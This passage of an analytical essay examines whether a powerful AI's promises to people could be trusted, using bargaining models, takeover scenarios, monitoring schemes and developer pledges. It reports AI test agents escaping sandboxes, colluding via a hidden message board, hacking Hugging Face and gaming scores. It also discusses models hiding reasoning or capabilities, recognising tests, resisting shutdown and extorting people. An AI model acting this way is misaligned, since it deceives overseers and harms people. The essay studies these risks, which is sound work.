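This conclusion holds only while people produce something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Suppose that after driving them out, it could run the mines itself and earn 7 units a period. The condition for taxing becomes 3δ ≥ 4, which can't hold however patient the AI is, because δ is never above 1. Mohseni's θ measures how close an AI is to this kind of self-sufficiency. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it does them, but they would need to have something it still valued.

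Thompson also sets a lower standard than Mohseni. An AI that taxes people forever does not take everything they have, but it may leave them far worse off than they were before AI. He accepts that his patient AI could be a "rational slave-owner" that looks after people because healthy slaves produce more.

### Whether human work would stay valuable

The usual economic argument that people would stay useful relies on comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can produce 1,000 units an hour by designing chips, or do as much bookkeeping in an hour as ten people. It is better at both jobs, but each hour it spends on bookkeeping loses it 1,000 units of chip design. It would therefore gain by paying the ten people less than 100 units each to do that hour of bookkeeping.

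The economics writer Noah Smith has made the best-known version of this case. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he stresses that he is claiming only that well-paid work for everyone is possible. His argument holds only if the supply of AI stays limited. If the land and power that support those ten people could instead run two more AI systems, one to do the bookkeeping and one to design chips, the owner would be 1,000 units an hour better off without the people. Mohseni notes that Smith recognises this exception.

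In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows only that θ is below 1. People also need their contribution to be worth more than the share they live on, and they must be able to claim that value without others undercutting them.

Some unequal partnerships in nature last, but Mohseni points out that in these cases the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have lived inside other cells for well over a billion years. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles took over their jobs.

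### Whether generosity would be cheap enough

An AI might keep people alive because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that sparing people would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so very slight concern for people might be enough for it to spare them.

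This is largely compatible with Mohseni's model. If people needed only a billionth of all resources to match their pre-AI welfare, an alignment below one in a million could be enough for an AI with a κ of 100 to give them that share, even if the AI could dictate terms. The two differ mainly over whether the share people need will shrink as fast as the AI's use for resources grows.

But the small size of a sacrifice does not give an AI a reason to make it. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that an AI capturing all of the Sun's output would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks.

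Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no concern for people and no outside incentive to spare them would let them die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might have picked up the motive in training, or it might expect others, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing people.

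Slight concern could still fail to protect people if the AI were very impatient, were racing other AIs, or never acted on such a minor priority. Allowing for this, he estimates a chance of around 70 per cent that small motives exist and are enough. He still expects about half of all people to die after such a takeover, partly because the takeover itself could kill many.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. One reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, arguing that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, it probably would not have taken over. It is much better established that an AI would give up little by sparing people than that it would want to spare them.

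Survival is also a low standard. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. Few of them would consider that a good bargain.

### Whether it would leave people alone

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less useful. Hunter-gatherers are no obstacle to most people's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. Barnett thinks a dominant AI would see humans in much the same way.

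The comparison is less comforting than he intends, because farmers and states took most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used. They often wanted the land more than they wanted to defeat anyone.

Barnett considers a similar objection about wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests. He gives three reasons to expect better treatment for humans. Humans can negotiate and make agreements, and they might use technology to enhance their own abilities. AIs might also adopt a rule against harming weaker agents, since each could one day be weaker than its successors. But an AI could follow a rule that protected older AIs but not humans.

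Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's case. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, people keep their pre-AI welfare without a bargain. Once the AI wants their land, energy or materials, its indifference to people no longer protects them.

A critic in the comments on Barnett's post describes how such a bargain could go wrong. An AI could offer not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth, and both sides would prefer this deal to the pandemic. It could then make a larger demand five minutes later. The best offer people could expect would get worse as they lost the power to resist, until the AI was offering only a painless death.

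Barnett replies that extortion would not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth that they could still retire comfortably. He admits he has not fully defended this claim. Growth alone can't establish it, because what people can secure may shrink while the economy grows. In Mohseni's model, people who can secure only 5 per cent of the resources remain at 0.393, below their baseline of 0.632, even when each unit is ten times as productive in their hands as it was before AI.

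## Whether an AI's commitment could be believed

An AI that had just extorted half of people's wealth could promise to ask for nothing more, but the promise would be worth paying for only if something made it believable. The same is true of friendlier bargains. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI & Society*, 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks how likely such bargains are to fail. He borrows the theory that political scientists use to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

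### Why people and AI might fail to reach a deal

Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate how people will respond, and have roughly human-level power. He defines war as any large, sustained and violent conflict fought for some goal. The AI side could be a single system, a swarm of identical ones or a very large company, and it would not need a government.

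In the bargaining model of war, two sides dispute some resources, and fighting destroys part of them. Suppose the resources are worth 1 and a war would destroy a fifth. If each side has an even chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 0.4. Such a division always exists if the sides agree on the odds and can trust each other to keep the deal.

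Suppose the AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and people put theirs at 0.6. The AI then expects 0.56 from a war and people expect 0.48. These total more than 1, so no division can satisfy both. This happens whenever the two estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1.25.

Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement, which he calls an information failure, to be unusually common. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. There has been no war between people and AI to learn from, and an AI might fight very quickly and by unfamiliar means. Two sides could still agree on odds that are hard to estimate, so he also gives reasons to expect their estimates to differ. An AI may analyse evidence very differently from people, and each side can gain by bluffing. Many people may also assume that machines will always obey, and so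 feel certain of winning and see no reason to bargain.

Goldstein also expects commitment problems, because AI keeps improving, perhaps in sudden jumps, which would put people in the position of the declining state in the port example. Some of the most important bargains would also change who is stronger. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and winning a right to improve itself would strengthen it, so the side that concedes has less to bargain with next time. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where the high ground strengthens whoever holds it.

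Even after a war began, both sides might want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can form such expectations around what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, obvious limits such as stopping at a river or border, or not using gas. An AI may have no civilians or cities to be spared in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Without shared limits like these, it would be hard even to word a promise of restraint so that both sides would recognise a breach.

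Goldstein leaves out AI that is dramatically stronger than people, because the stronger side would lose so little by fighting that in his model it would have no reason to make peace. He therefore makes no prediction about a dominant AI. He describes the period before one exists, when people can still refuse a deal and an AI still has reasons to offer one. He treats human-level power as a wide range, but if AI passed through that range in a few months, there would be little time to negotiate.

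### Reading an AI's reasoning

Foreign governments could judge American promises partly by listening to Americans argue about them. The nearest equivalent in an AI is its chain of thought, the text that many models write as they work through a task.

An AI's chain of thought can be revealing. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's chain of thought, in which the agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but then noted that the goal was a solution.

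OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. It found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test by looking up the answers. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several warning signs. The agents' reasoning was readable, but too few people had read it and understood what it meant.

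A model's written reasoning can also become less informative when developers act on it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model they penalised for writing about cheating could learn to keep cheating while writing about it less. In a 2024 experiment by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4, a much older model, slipped hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time.

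A chain of thought has no equivalent of the opposition party in Congress, because the same system writes the text and takes the action. The agents' candour in July is an encouraging sign about current models, but a far more capable system might have stronger reasons to hide its plans and would be better at hiding them.

### What outsiders can inspect and influence

Outsiders currently depend on an AI's developer for access to it. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's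 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own timeline starts on 12 May, when an agent left the first message for others, and ends on 19 July.

A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have. METR itself wants deeper inquiries, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says would examine whether agents tried to deceive people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

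The investigators could examine what the agents had done, but they had no say in what OpenAI did next. America's allies could lobby as well as observe. People influence today's AI systems mainly by complaining to developers or taking their money elsewhere, which works as long as a developer controls the system and wants customers. An AI that controlled its own training could still invite comments, but it could stop whenever it liked.

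### Copies as veto points

The Senate can restrain a president because senators answer to different voters. A dominant AI might consist of many copies of one model, and its developers might let some copies block the actions of others. Suppose three copies each have a 90% chance of blocking a breach of a promise. If they judge independently, all three will miss one breach in a thousand. If they always react alike because they share the same dispositions, they will miss one in ten, the same as a single copy.

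The July incident offers some evidence on how alike copies are. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI says a single research model drove most of the attack, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

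One of the copies, quoted on LessWrong, decided to stay out because it judged another agent's activity malicious. A different copy hesitated over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. So copies of a model can disagree when they have seen different things, but they can also persuade each other to drop their doubts.

The agent that refused to take part could not stop the others, so its refusal did little to help Hugging Face. Developers could give such an agent, or a different model, the power to block others. They would still face the problem Stasavage found in English politics, where a veto protected lenders only if the people who held it wanted the debts paid.

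Shared dispositions could also weaken people's position in a negotiation. Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. People would then be less able to get better terms by playing the AIs off against one another.

### What a good record can prove

States keep some promises because breaking them would drive away future partners. An AI with millions of users could build a record of keeping its promises much faster than any state, but that record would restrain it only while it needed people's cooperation, and a dominant AI might not need it.

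The AI's record of restraint would also come entirely from a time when people could still retrain the AI or shut it down, so it could not show whether the restraint was internalised or calculated. A strong state's seventy years of peace would leave the same doubt if the state would not have gained from attacking during that time.

Developers, unlike foreign ministries, can stage the same temptation thousands of times, using copies of a system that remember nothing of earlier tests. If the copies share the same dispositions, testing one also gives evidence about the rest. Suppose that an unreliable system would break its promise in 5 per cent of the tests it took for real situations, and that a reliable system never would. Suppose also that the developer initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the system is unreliable. The table shows how far that probability should fall after a run of tests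 without a breach.

| Chance that an unreliable system can recognise every test | After 20 tests | After 100 tests | After 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 23% | 23% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the system certainly can't recognise the tests, passing a hundred of them is very reassuring. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it can, the developer's doubt never falls below 23 per cent, however many tests it passes. Testers would also struggle to simulate the most important temptation, a situation in which nobody could ever punish the AI again. They would have to deceive the AI about its whole situation, and a far more capable system would be hard to fool.

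Some of the agents in July read a published description of their test and concluded that a correct answer would count only if they had found it in the intended way. They therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days, but gained nothing by it because OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check how answers were found. This shows that current models try to work out how their tests operate and can get it wrong, but these agents were behaving badly, so it isn't evidence that models behave well to impress their testers.

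Nobody had asked the agents for a promise, so they did not break one. They were working on tasks that OpenAI had set, some of which may have had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The incident is good evidence that a capable system under pressure may get around limits its developer thought were secure, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do with lasting power, because that would depend on how people had trained it.

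### Retraining and successor models

When the United States elects a new president, its partners at least know when the change happened and who is now in charge. An AI can change while its developer is training it. In a training run that contributed to the research model behind the attack, OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the test environment became more common as the run went on. A promise the model made early in that run would have been weak evidence of how it would behave by the end.

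After the incident, OpenAI locked away the model's weights and stepped up its alignment training. These sensible precautions show how completely a developer can replace one system with another. It is unclear whether anyone could have held the successor to a commitment made by the withdrawn model. This is the same type shift problem, except that changes may come every few months instead of every four years.

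An AI could offer more continuity than any state in one respect. A developer can keep a model's weights unchanged and check that a data centre is running exactly those weights, whereas nobody can keep a government unchanged. Ten years later, the model would still be the same party that made the promise. But newer systems would probably have overtaken it by then, and its promise would not bind them. If the model had designed one of those systems, people would need to know whether its promise covered what it built.

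### Commitments written into a program

Software also allows a kind of commitment that no government can make. Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single round, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

Each player could instead hand the decision to a program that can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program won't cooperate and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

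The rule is brittle, because one extra space in the code would stop two friendly programs from cooperating. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a sturdier design. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 0.05, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate, after about 20 nested simulations on average, and a program that always tries to exploit its partner succeeds only one time in 20.

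Since 2020, researchers in cooperative AI, who study how AI systems and people could work together better, have discussed conditional commitments of this kind as a possible advantage of AI. As of 2025, they had not found a practical use for programs that read one another's code.

Today's models are a poor fit for the idea. The code that runs a language model is fairly readable, but the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and nobody can yet tell from them whether it will keep a promise. An inspector could confirm that the weights match the ones that passed earlier tests without learning how the model would respond to something new. People can't submit themselves as programs, either. Two AIs might therefore learn to trust each other before people had good reason to trust either of them, and could use that trust to act together against people.

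A program that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead, which might have deterred an attack but would have left little chance to correct a mistake. A program also restrains its owner only while the owner can't replace it, and a dominant AI that controlled its own computers could run different code.

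### A promise made while people can still halt development

Mohseni uses a two-period bargaining model to work out what a believable promise would be worth. People and an AI first agree on a division of resources while the AI still depends on people. People can then preserve this agreement by halting the development of more capable, independent AI, or they can let development go ahead and bargain again later. They halt it if they expect the second bargain to leave them worse off than the first.

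In one of Mohseni's examples, an AI with an alignment of 0.8 starts out so dependent that the first agreement gives people all the resources, raising their welfare from 0.632 before AI to 0.95. More advanced AI would make resources productive enough for people to reach 0.95 with 30 per cent of them. If the AI could guarantee people 31 per cent, they would be slightly better off than under the first agreement, and the AI would have 69 per cent for its own goal instead of none.

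But if the later AI needs no help from people and can dictate terms, then with an alignment of 0.8 it would not choose to give them 31 per cent, and their welfare would fall to about 0.13. People can foresee this, so they halt development. The outcome is inefficient because both sides miss a gain they could have shared. Mohseni proves that if the AI could bind itself in the first period to a share in the second, people would halt only when no division could have made one side better off without hurting the other.

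A sufficiently aligned AI would not need to bind itself, but in this example its alignment would have to be at least 0.995. Moderate alignment can make matters worse, because a more aligned AI offers people a better first agreement and so gives them more to lose by going on. Mohseni varied the later AI's independence and bargaining power and found inefficient halts in 65 per cent of the combinations when alignment was 0, and in 86 per cent when it was 0.8.

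The proof shows why a believable promise would be valuable, but it doesn't supply one. Any enforcement method would have to bind an AI that might later be clever enough to get around it. The terms would also depend on which side was stronger at the time of the agreement. Mohseni therefore thinks such a commitment is most likely to work if people secure it while they can still halt development. The model makes a halt look easier than it is because it treats people as a single party. In reality, rival companies and governments would have to stop together.

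People would also have to know when to halt the AI, which might have a reason to mislead them. Suppose people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and the AI gains 10 if allowed to continue but loses 1 by hiding its abilities. Hiding is then the better choice unless evaluators would catch it more than nine times in ten. Mohseni finds that if highly capable AIs are rare enough for people to let apparently weak ones continue, both aligned and misaligned systems will hide their abilities, so catching an AI doing this would not reveal whether it was aligned. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

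## Institutions proposed to bind an AI, and who would enforce them

A commitment that people secure while they can still halt development will protect them later only if someone can still make the AI worse off for breaking it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, the philosopher who wrote about war between people and AI, would start with the courts. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can.

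### Why both sides would attack

Under present law an AI is its developer's property. If an AI's goals overlap with its developer's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the developer will want to switch off or retrain the first system, and the police and courts would back the developer. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist and to disable anyone who might step in. Everyone would then share the danger created by a replacement that benefits the company.

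Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and an AI each choose once, at the same time, whether to attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. A side that attacks would try to defeat the other completely, because a partial attack invites a counterattack. Their payoff table lists people's payoff first.

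| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore the AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI ignores people, they get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. The AI has the same payoffs, so both attack and get 2,000 in total, when they would have got 6,000 by ignoring each other.

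Only the order of the numbers matters, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other orders are possible. If the two sides depended on each other so heavily that a successful surprise attack was worth only 2,500, each would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would be enough. People could not credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI improved, and the AI would gain from it roughly what people lost. A contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other would not work either, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

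### How trade could change the game

Ordinary contracts involve much smaller stakes. People might give an AI some computing power for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. If either side cheated, a court could order the cheater to pay, and both sides would survive to make another deal. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue if somebody damaged or stole it. Salib and Goldstein think the AI could probably do without political rights such as the vote.

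Their payoffs can show how much trade might be needed. Suppose trade adds g a year to each side's payoff for as long as neither attacks, and δ is again the value today of a unit received a year from now. Attacking a peaceful partner gains 2,000, so trade outweighs the temptation if:

g/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,000

Each side has to gain at least 100 a year if δ is 0.95, and at least 400 if δ is 0.8.

Fear could still cause a war, because a side that is certain of being attacked does better by attacking too. With δ at 0.95 and trade worth 150 a year, each side will hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too. If trade is worth 550 a year, a 10% chance is enough. Large gains from trade therefore make peace much less fragile, though they don't guarantee it.

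Trade also makes ordinary penalties useful, because an AI with property and contracts has something a court can take away. Salib and Goldstein see property and contract rights as the foundation for laws that would punish AIs for fraud or violence.

A court might enforce the separate contracts, but nobody has to enforce the larger peace, because an AI that destroys its trading partners automatically loses the trade. This is the proposal's most attractive feature, but the loss shrinks as the AI learns to do without people. If the AI's gain in the example fell from 150 a year to 50, trade would be worth only 1,000 to it, and it would attack even if it were sure that people never would. People who foresaw this would be in the position of the declining state in the port example, so trade that will lose its value later may not keep the peace now.

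The AI could also spend its earnings on computers and robots that make it independent sooner. Salib and Goldstein consider the danger that AIs will use contracts to gain power, but expect that, on balance, the rights will reduce the risk of conflict.

They offer the plan only for AI systems of intermediate power. It excludes "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from people, and systems weak enough for people to switch off at will. They expect the range in between to be wide because of comparative advantage, though Mohseni expects the gains from trade to vanish as AI stops depending on people. On either view, the proposal is meant for the years before a dominant AI exists.

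*The case for AI property rights* offers a reason why property might protect people even if they no longer did any useful work. If AIs own property too, they rely on everyone's expectation that owners keep what they have. Taking people's property would weaken this expectation and so threaten the AIs' own property.

This could happen only if AIs saw an attack on human owners as a precedent for attacks on themselves. The United States took land from Native Americans for generations while its settlers remained fairly confident of their own land titles. AIs could similarly distinguish their property from ours, and might find it easy to do so.

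### AIs that police one another

One or more developers could try to reproduce divided government by running several AIs that can each block or punish the others. Rival AIs would have reasons to stop any one of them from taking over, but they could do that and still agree to leave people very little. The check helps people only if some AIs punish others for harming humans.

Mohseni works out how strict the punishment must be. In the model, aligned AIs leave people a share x of their resources, and misaligned ones leave them nothing. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, so aligned AIs are at a disadvantage because they give something away. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ (sigma) of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if:

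σq < x

Suppose aligned AIs leave people a tenth of their resources and keep 0.9. If a misaligned AI loses half of everything it has when detected, it keeps 1 − 0.5q on average, where q is the detection rate. The rate has to reach 0.2 to bring that share down to 0.9. At a rate of 0.1, a misaligned AI would keep 0.95, and misaligned variants that began with 1 per cent of the resources would hold half of them after about 92 periods.

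The more generous the aligned AIs are, the harder they are to protect. If they left people 0.3 instead of 0.1, detection would have to reach 0.6. The penalty matters as much as detection, because even perfect detection would not stop a misaligned AI from spreading if monitors could remove only 5 per cent of its resources.

So far, the monitors' loyalty has stayed constant. But if developers draw monitors from the same population as the AIs they check, a misaligned monitor may let other misaligned systems pass. Detection then falls as misalignment spreads, which makes further spread easier. Mohseni finds a tipping point below which misaligned variants die out and above which they take over. In the table, the share is always 0.1 and the penalty is always 0.5.

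| Detection rate when every monitor is aligned | Misaligned share at the tipping point |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0% |

Good monitors can therefore cope with a lot of misalignment if it spreads slowly. But it might spread quickly, because a developer can update thousands of copies of a model in a day. One flawed update could push the whole population past the tipping point before any monitor reported a problem.

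Having many AIs that care about people also creates a free-rider problem. If one AI supports people, the others that care about them get what they want without giving anything. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives only when every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The AIs that hold back keep more and grow faster. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls until they are no better off than before AI, and a single well-aligned AI can't prevent this.

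Mohseni also simulated competition between AI variants as AI moved from depending on people (0) to not depending on them (1). Average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level at 0.75 without competition, at 0.68 with slow competition, and at 0.29 with fast competition, even though highly aligned AIs were monitoring the rest. The exact figures depend on Mohseni's settings, including an assumption that detection gets worse as AI becomes more capable.

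Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. People could do this, but they may not understand what they are watching. Another developer's AI might understand more, though it could share the same faults if its developer trained it similarly. Somebody still has to take away half of a misaligned AI's resources. A company can do this to a model that runs in its own data centre, but not if the AI controls the data centre and can defend it.

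### Authority over people who cannot check it

Even if an AI kept to its limits, people might have good reasons not to accept its authority. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with a narrow public role such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Its powers have constitutional limits, and human institutions can override or dissolve it and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job, and applies six conditions from political theory and AI safety research to this case.

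| Condition | What it requires | Result for a far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can judge the reasons for its decisions | Fails |
| Accountability | It must explain itself, and others can penalise it | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails |
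| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Fails |
| Resilience | The wider system still works if it breaks down | Fails |

Legitimacy fails because people could not follow the AI's reasoning, a problem Rost distinguishes from ordinary secrecy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, provided they received warnings about its limits. The program's maker kept its method secret, but people could have understood it. Publishing the reasoning behind a decision won't help if no human can follow that reasoning.

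People could judge the AI by its results instead, as they judge a central bank by inflation. Rost takes this idea seriously but points out that a very capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it. Its decisions would also affect so much that nobody could easily tell what would have happened without it.

His standard for domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it has an unchecked ability to interfere, even if it never does. An AI that people could not overrule in practice would therefore dominate them however kindly it behaved. This standard is so demanding that the United States would have struggled to avoid dominating Luxembourg in 1949, yet Luxembourg still joined NATO. People might likewise accept an arrangement with an AI that failed the standard, even though they would depend on its goodwill.

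Subsidiarity fails more gradually. Legislatures that saw the AI do its first job well might give it a second and a third, each by a proper vote. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers and get approval afterwards. The boundaries between its work and everyone else's would be unclear. Resilience fails because so much would depend on a single system.

Rost thinks better design might solve these last two problems, for instance with an independent body to judge boundary disputes and several AIs to check one another. He believes legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory.

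His most useful point is that safeguards can fail together. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislature, which may also be able to replace its governor, so one weak check leaves the others working. But each of these checks relies on overseers who can tell whether the bank is doing well. If overseers can't judge an AI's work, publishing its records, questioning it and penalising it all become less effective at once. Adding a second committee that understands no more than the first would help little.

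One could object that Rost takes his conditions from democratic theory, which assumes that rulers and citizens think in similar ways, so an AI defined as far beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same conditions. This shows that the conditions can be met, but the finding on legitimacy still follows largely from how he defines the case. A mathematician can often check a proof she could never have found, and an AI that gave its reasons in a form people could check might similarly pass. Rost accepts that his finding would change if the AI's reasoning were hard to inspect rather than beyond human understanding.

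### Restraint written into an AI's values

A corrigible AI of this kind would have to accept limits that it could overcome. Rost sees three ways this might happen. The AI might value the limits, but this, as he says, restates the alignment problem. Its design might make the limits impossible to escape, but nobody has shown how to achieve this for such a capable system. Or it might lack the ability to escape them, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. He leaves open another possibility, that the AI might decide for itself that keeping people's trust was useful. That would be calculated restraint, and it would last only as long as their trust was useful.

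Some developers already try to write restraint into an AI's values. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company tries to give its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI during the present period, even if Claude is convinced its ethical judgement is right. Claude may object openly or refuse to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape. Claude is also given a short list of absolute prohibitions, which apply however persuasive the argument for breaking them. One forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power.

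Seizing power illegitimately has historically required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Anthropic worries that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary, so it wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might, even when the order comes from Anthropic. In Myerson's model, the captains restrain their ruler in a similar way, but to protect their own incomes. Copies of Claude would refuse because of how Anthropic had trained them, so a flaw in the training could stop all of them from refusing at once.

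A constitution of this sort, unlike a binding institution, is meant to change what the AI tries to do. While Anthropic controls the model, it can retrain or withdraw a version that breaks the rules. Once nobody can do that, only the model's own dispositions can keep it to the rules, which makes the constitution a method of alignment rather than an outside constraint. The same is true of any law still in force after humans lose their leverage over the AI, since Mohseni points out that its enforcer would be another AI or something inside the AI itself.

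Still, getting an AI to follow firm rules may be easier than other kinds of alignment. An AI that reliably refuses to do a few terrible things does not need to weigh human welfare against its own goal at exactly the right rate. Testers can also check for a specific refusal more easily than for good values in general. But a list of prohibitions can be incomplete, so an AI could leave people much worse off without breaking any of them.

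An AI may also learn something slightly different from what its developer wrote, such as caring about people's approval instead of their welfare. Mohseni calculates that an AI with an alignment of 0.9 behaves like one with 0.82 if only half of its care tracks people's real welfare, and like one with 0.47 if only a tenth does.

### What developers have promised about themselves

Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution at any time, so people who rely on the document are also relying on the company. Developers have also made promises about their own conduct, and they changed several of them in 2026.

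Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful rival carries on. But developers are most tempted to cut corners when they face competition, so Anthropic dropped the pledge for the situation in which outsiders had most reason to want it. Anthropic had written the pledge and could withdraw it by publishing a new version, whereas the United States had to give a year's notice to leave the Paris Agreement.

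In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators who are there all the time should notice more than METR's investigators could in six days at OpenAI, but a company that can dismiss them has not given up much control. Their presence matters most if they can publish their findings without the company's permission and if somebody who reads those findings can stop the work.

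On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. His anger could seriously hurt a firm that wants government contracts, but only as long as he continues to care about the accord.

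California has gone further by penalizing developers that break their own safety promises. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. If a developer does not follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The fine is small for companies of this size, but unlike the other arrangements, it does not depend on the developer's consent.

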